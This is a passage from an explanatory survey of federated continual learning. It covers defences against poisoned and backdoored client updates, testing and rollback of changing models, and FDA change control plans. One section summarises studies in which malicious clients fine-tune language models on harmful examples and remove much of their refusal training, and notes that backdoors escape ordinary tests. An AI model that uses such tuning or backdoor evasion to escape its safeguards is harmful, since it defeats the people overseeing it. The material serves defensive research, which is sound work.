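- **Sums over small groups.** Suppose 100 clients form ten groups, honest clients return about 1 and one attacker returns 50. That group's average is 5.9, so the server can discard it, along with nine honest clients. If the attacker returns 5 instead, the group's average is 1.4, which may not stand out. Each client's update is also hidden among only nine others, not 99.
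- **Trusted hardware.** A protected chip can ensure that a client runs the prescribed training, as Wang and colleagues suggest. It can't prevent the client from training on poisoned data.

Clipping updates to limit their size and adding noise, as in differential privacy, also works with summed updates. This reduced the damage in the 2018 tests, but clipping and noise together didn't stop backdoor leakage over long training. None of these compromises solves the problem of the honest newcomer, and the small groups make it worse, because a new disease at one hospital can cause its whole group to lose influence.

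The server can also test the combined model after each round, which doesn't require individual updates. The method of Jia and colleagues for tracing attackers afterwards does require a record of what each client contributed. It starts from an input that the finished model misclassified and identifies the malicious clients responsible for the error.

### Weakening a language model's safety training

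Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and further tuning can undo this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by tuning it on ten harmful examples. Their work involved one customer tuning one model, without federation.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on model safety in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*. The attacker controlled the training data of some clients, which tuned their copies of the model on harmful examples while the others used normal ones. The attack lowered the share of safe answers by up to 70%. Existing federated defences recovered at most four percentage points, plausibly because clients tune on such different data that harmful examples don't produce obvious outliers. Further safety tuning on the server recovered up to 69 points,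 and it is compatible with secure aggregation because it works on the finished model.

These experiments didn't involve a stream of tasks. In continual tuning, each stage would start with whatever safety the model had left after the previous one, so the server would have to repeat the safety test and the repair after every stage. An operator could also treat refusing harmful requests as an old task and protect it by replaying examples, which the server can generate without any client's data. The evidence so far doesn't show whether this would work against malicious clients over many stages.

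### Testing and approving a changing model

A test result applies to one version of the model, and every round produces a new version. The operator therefore has to choose which versions to test and release, and keep the released version fixed until the next one passes.

The server may have no examples of a new class to test on. The overview *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes *federated evaluation*, in which clients that took no part in training test the model on their own data and return only scores. For a new disease, there may be few such clients. If one hospital has 20 test cases and the model gets 18 right, the measured accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Malicious clients can also report false scores, and taking the median to limit their effect would again hide the result from the one hospital with the new disease.

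An ordinary test is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the model behaves normally without the trigger. Even if the trigger occurs naturally in one of every 10,000 inputs, a test set of 5,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of containing no triggers. Testing can catch forgetting and general damage, but protecting against backdoors requires limiting what clients can change.

*Staged release* limits the harm from problems that testing misses. In the same overview's procedure for phones, staff first check the new model, then some devices run it while others keep the old one. The operator compares the two before releasing the new model to everyone. If the new model does badly, the operator can return to the old one before many users are affected.

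This *rollback* is simple if the problem shows up at once. But an attack might enter during task 3 and be discovered only after task 8. Going back to the version from task 2 removes the attack along with everything the model learned in six tasks, and the clients may have deleted the data needed to relearn it. Poisoned examples in clients' replay memories would also survive the rollback and re-enter the model in the next round. Rollback therefore works best with frequent checks like Hu and Duan's, which limit the loss to at most two tasks at a time, or with closed-form methods that can subtract one client's contribution and keep the rest.

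Medical software adds a legal question. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Congress gave the FDA the power in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which covers certain future changes in advance. According to the FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, from December 2024, such a plan has three parts:

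1. A description of the planned changes, including whether they will apply to all devices or differ from site to site.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer can then release any update that follows the plan without a new submission. Changes outside the plan generally need one, and the device has to keep its intended use. Retraining a chest X-ray model on images from new scanners could fit such a plan, since the diseases stay the same. Adding a new disease would often change the intended use, so much of class-incremental learning would probably still need new submissions. A manufacturer using federated learning would also have to decide in advance how to test each version on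 records it can't see, and which hospitals will supply the test cases.
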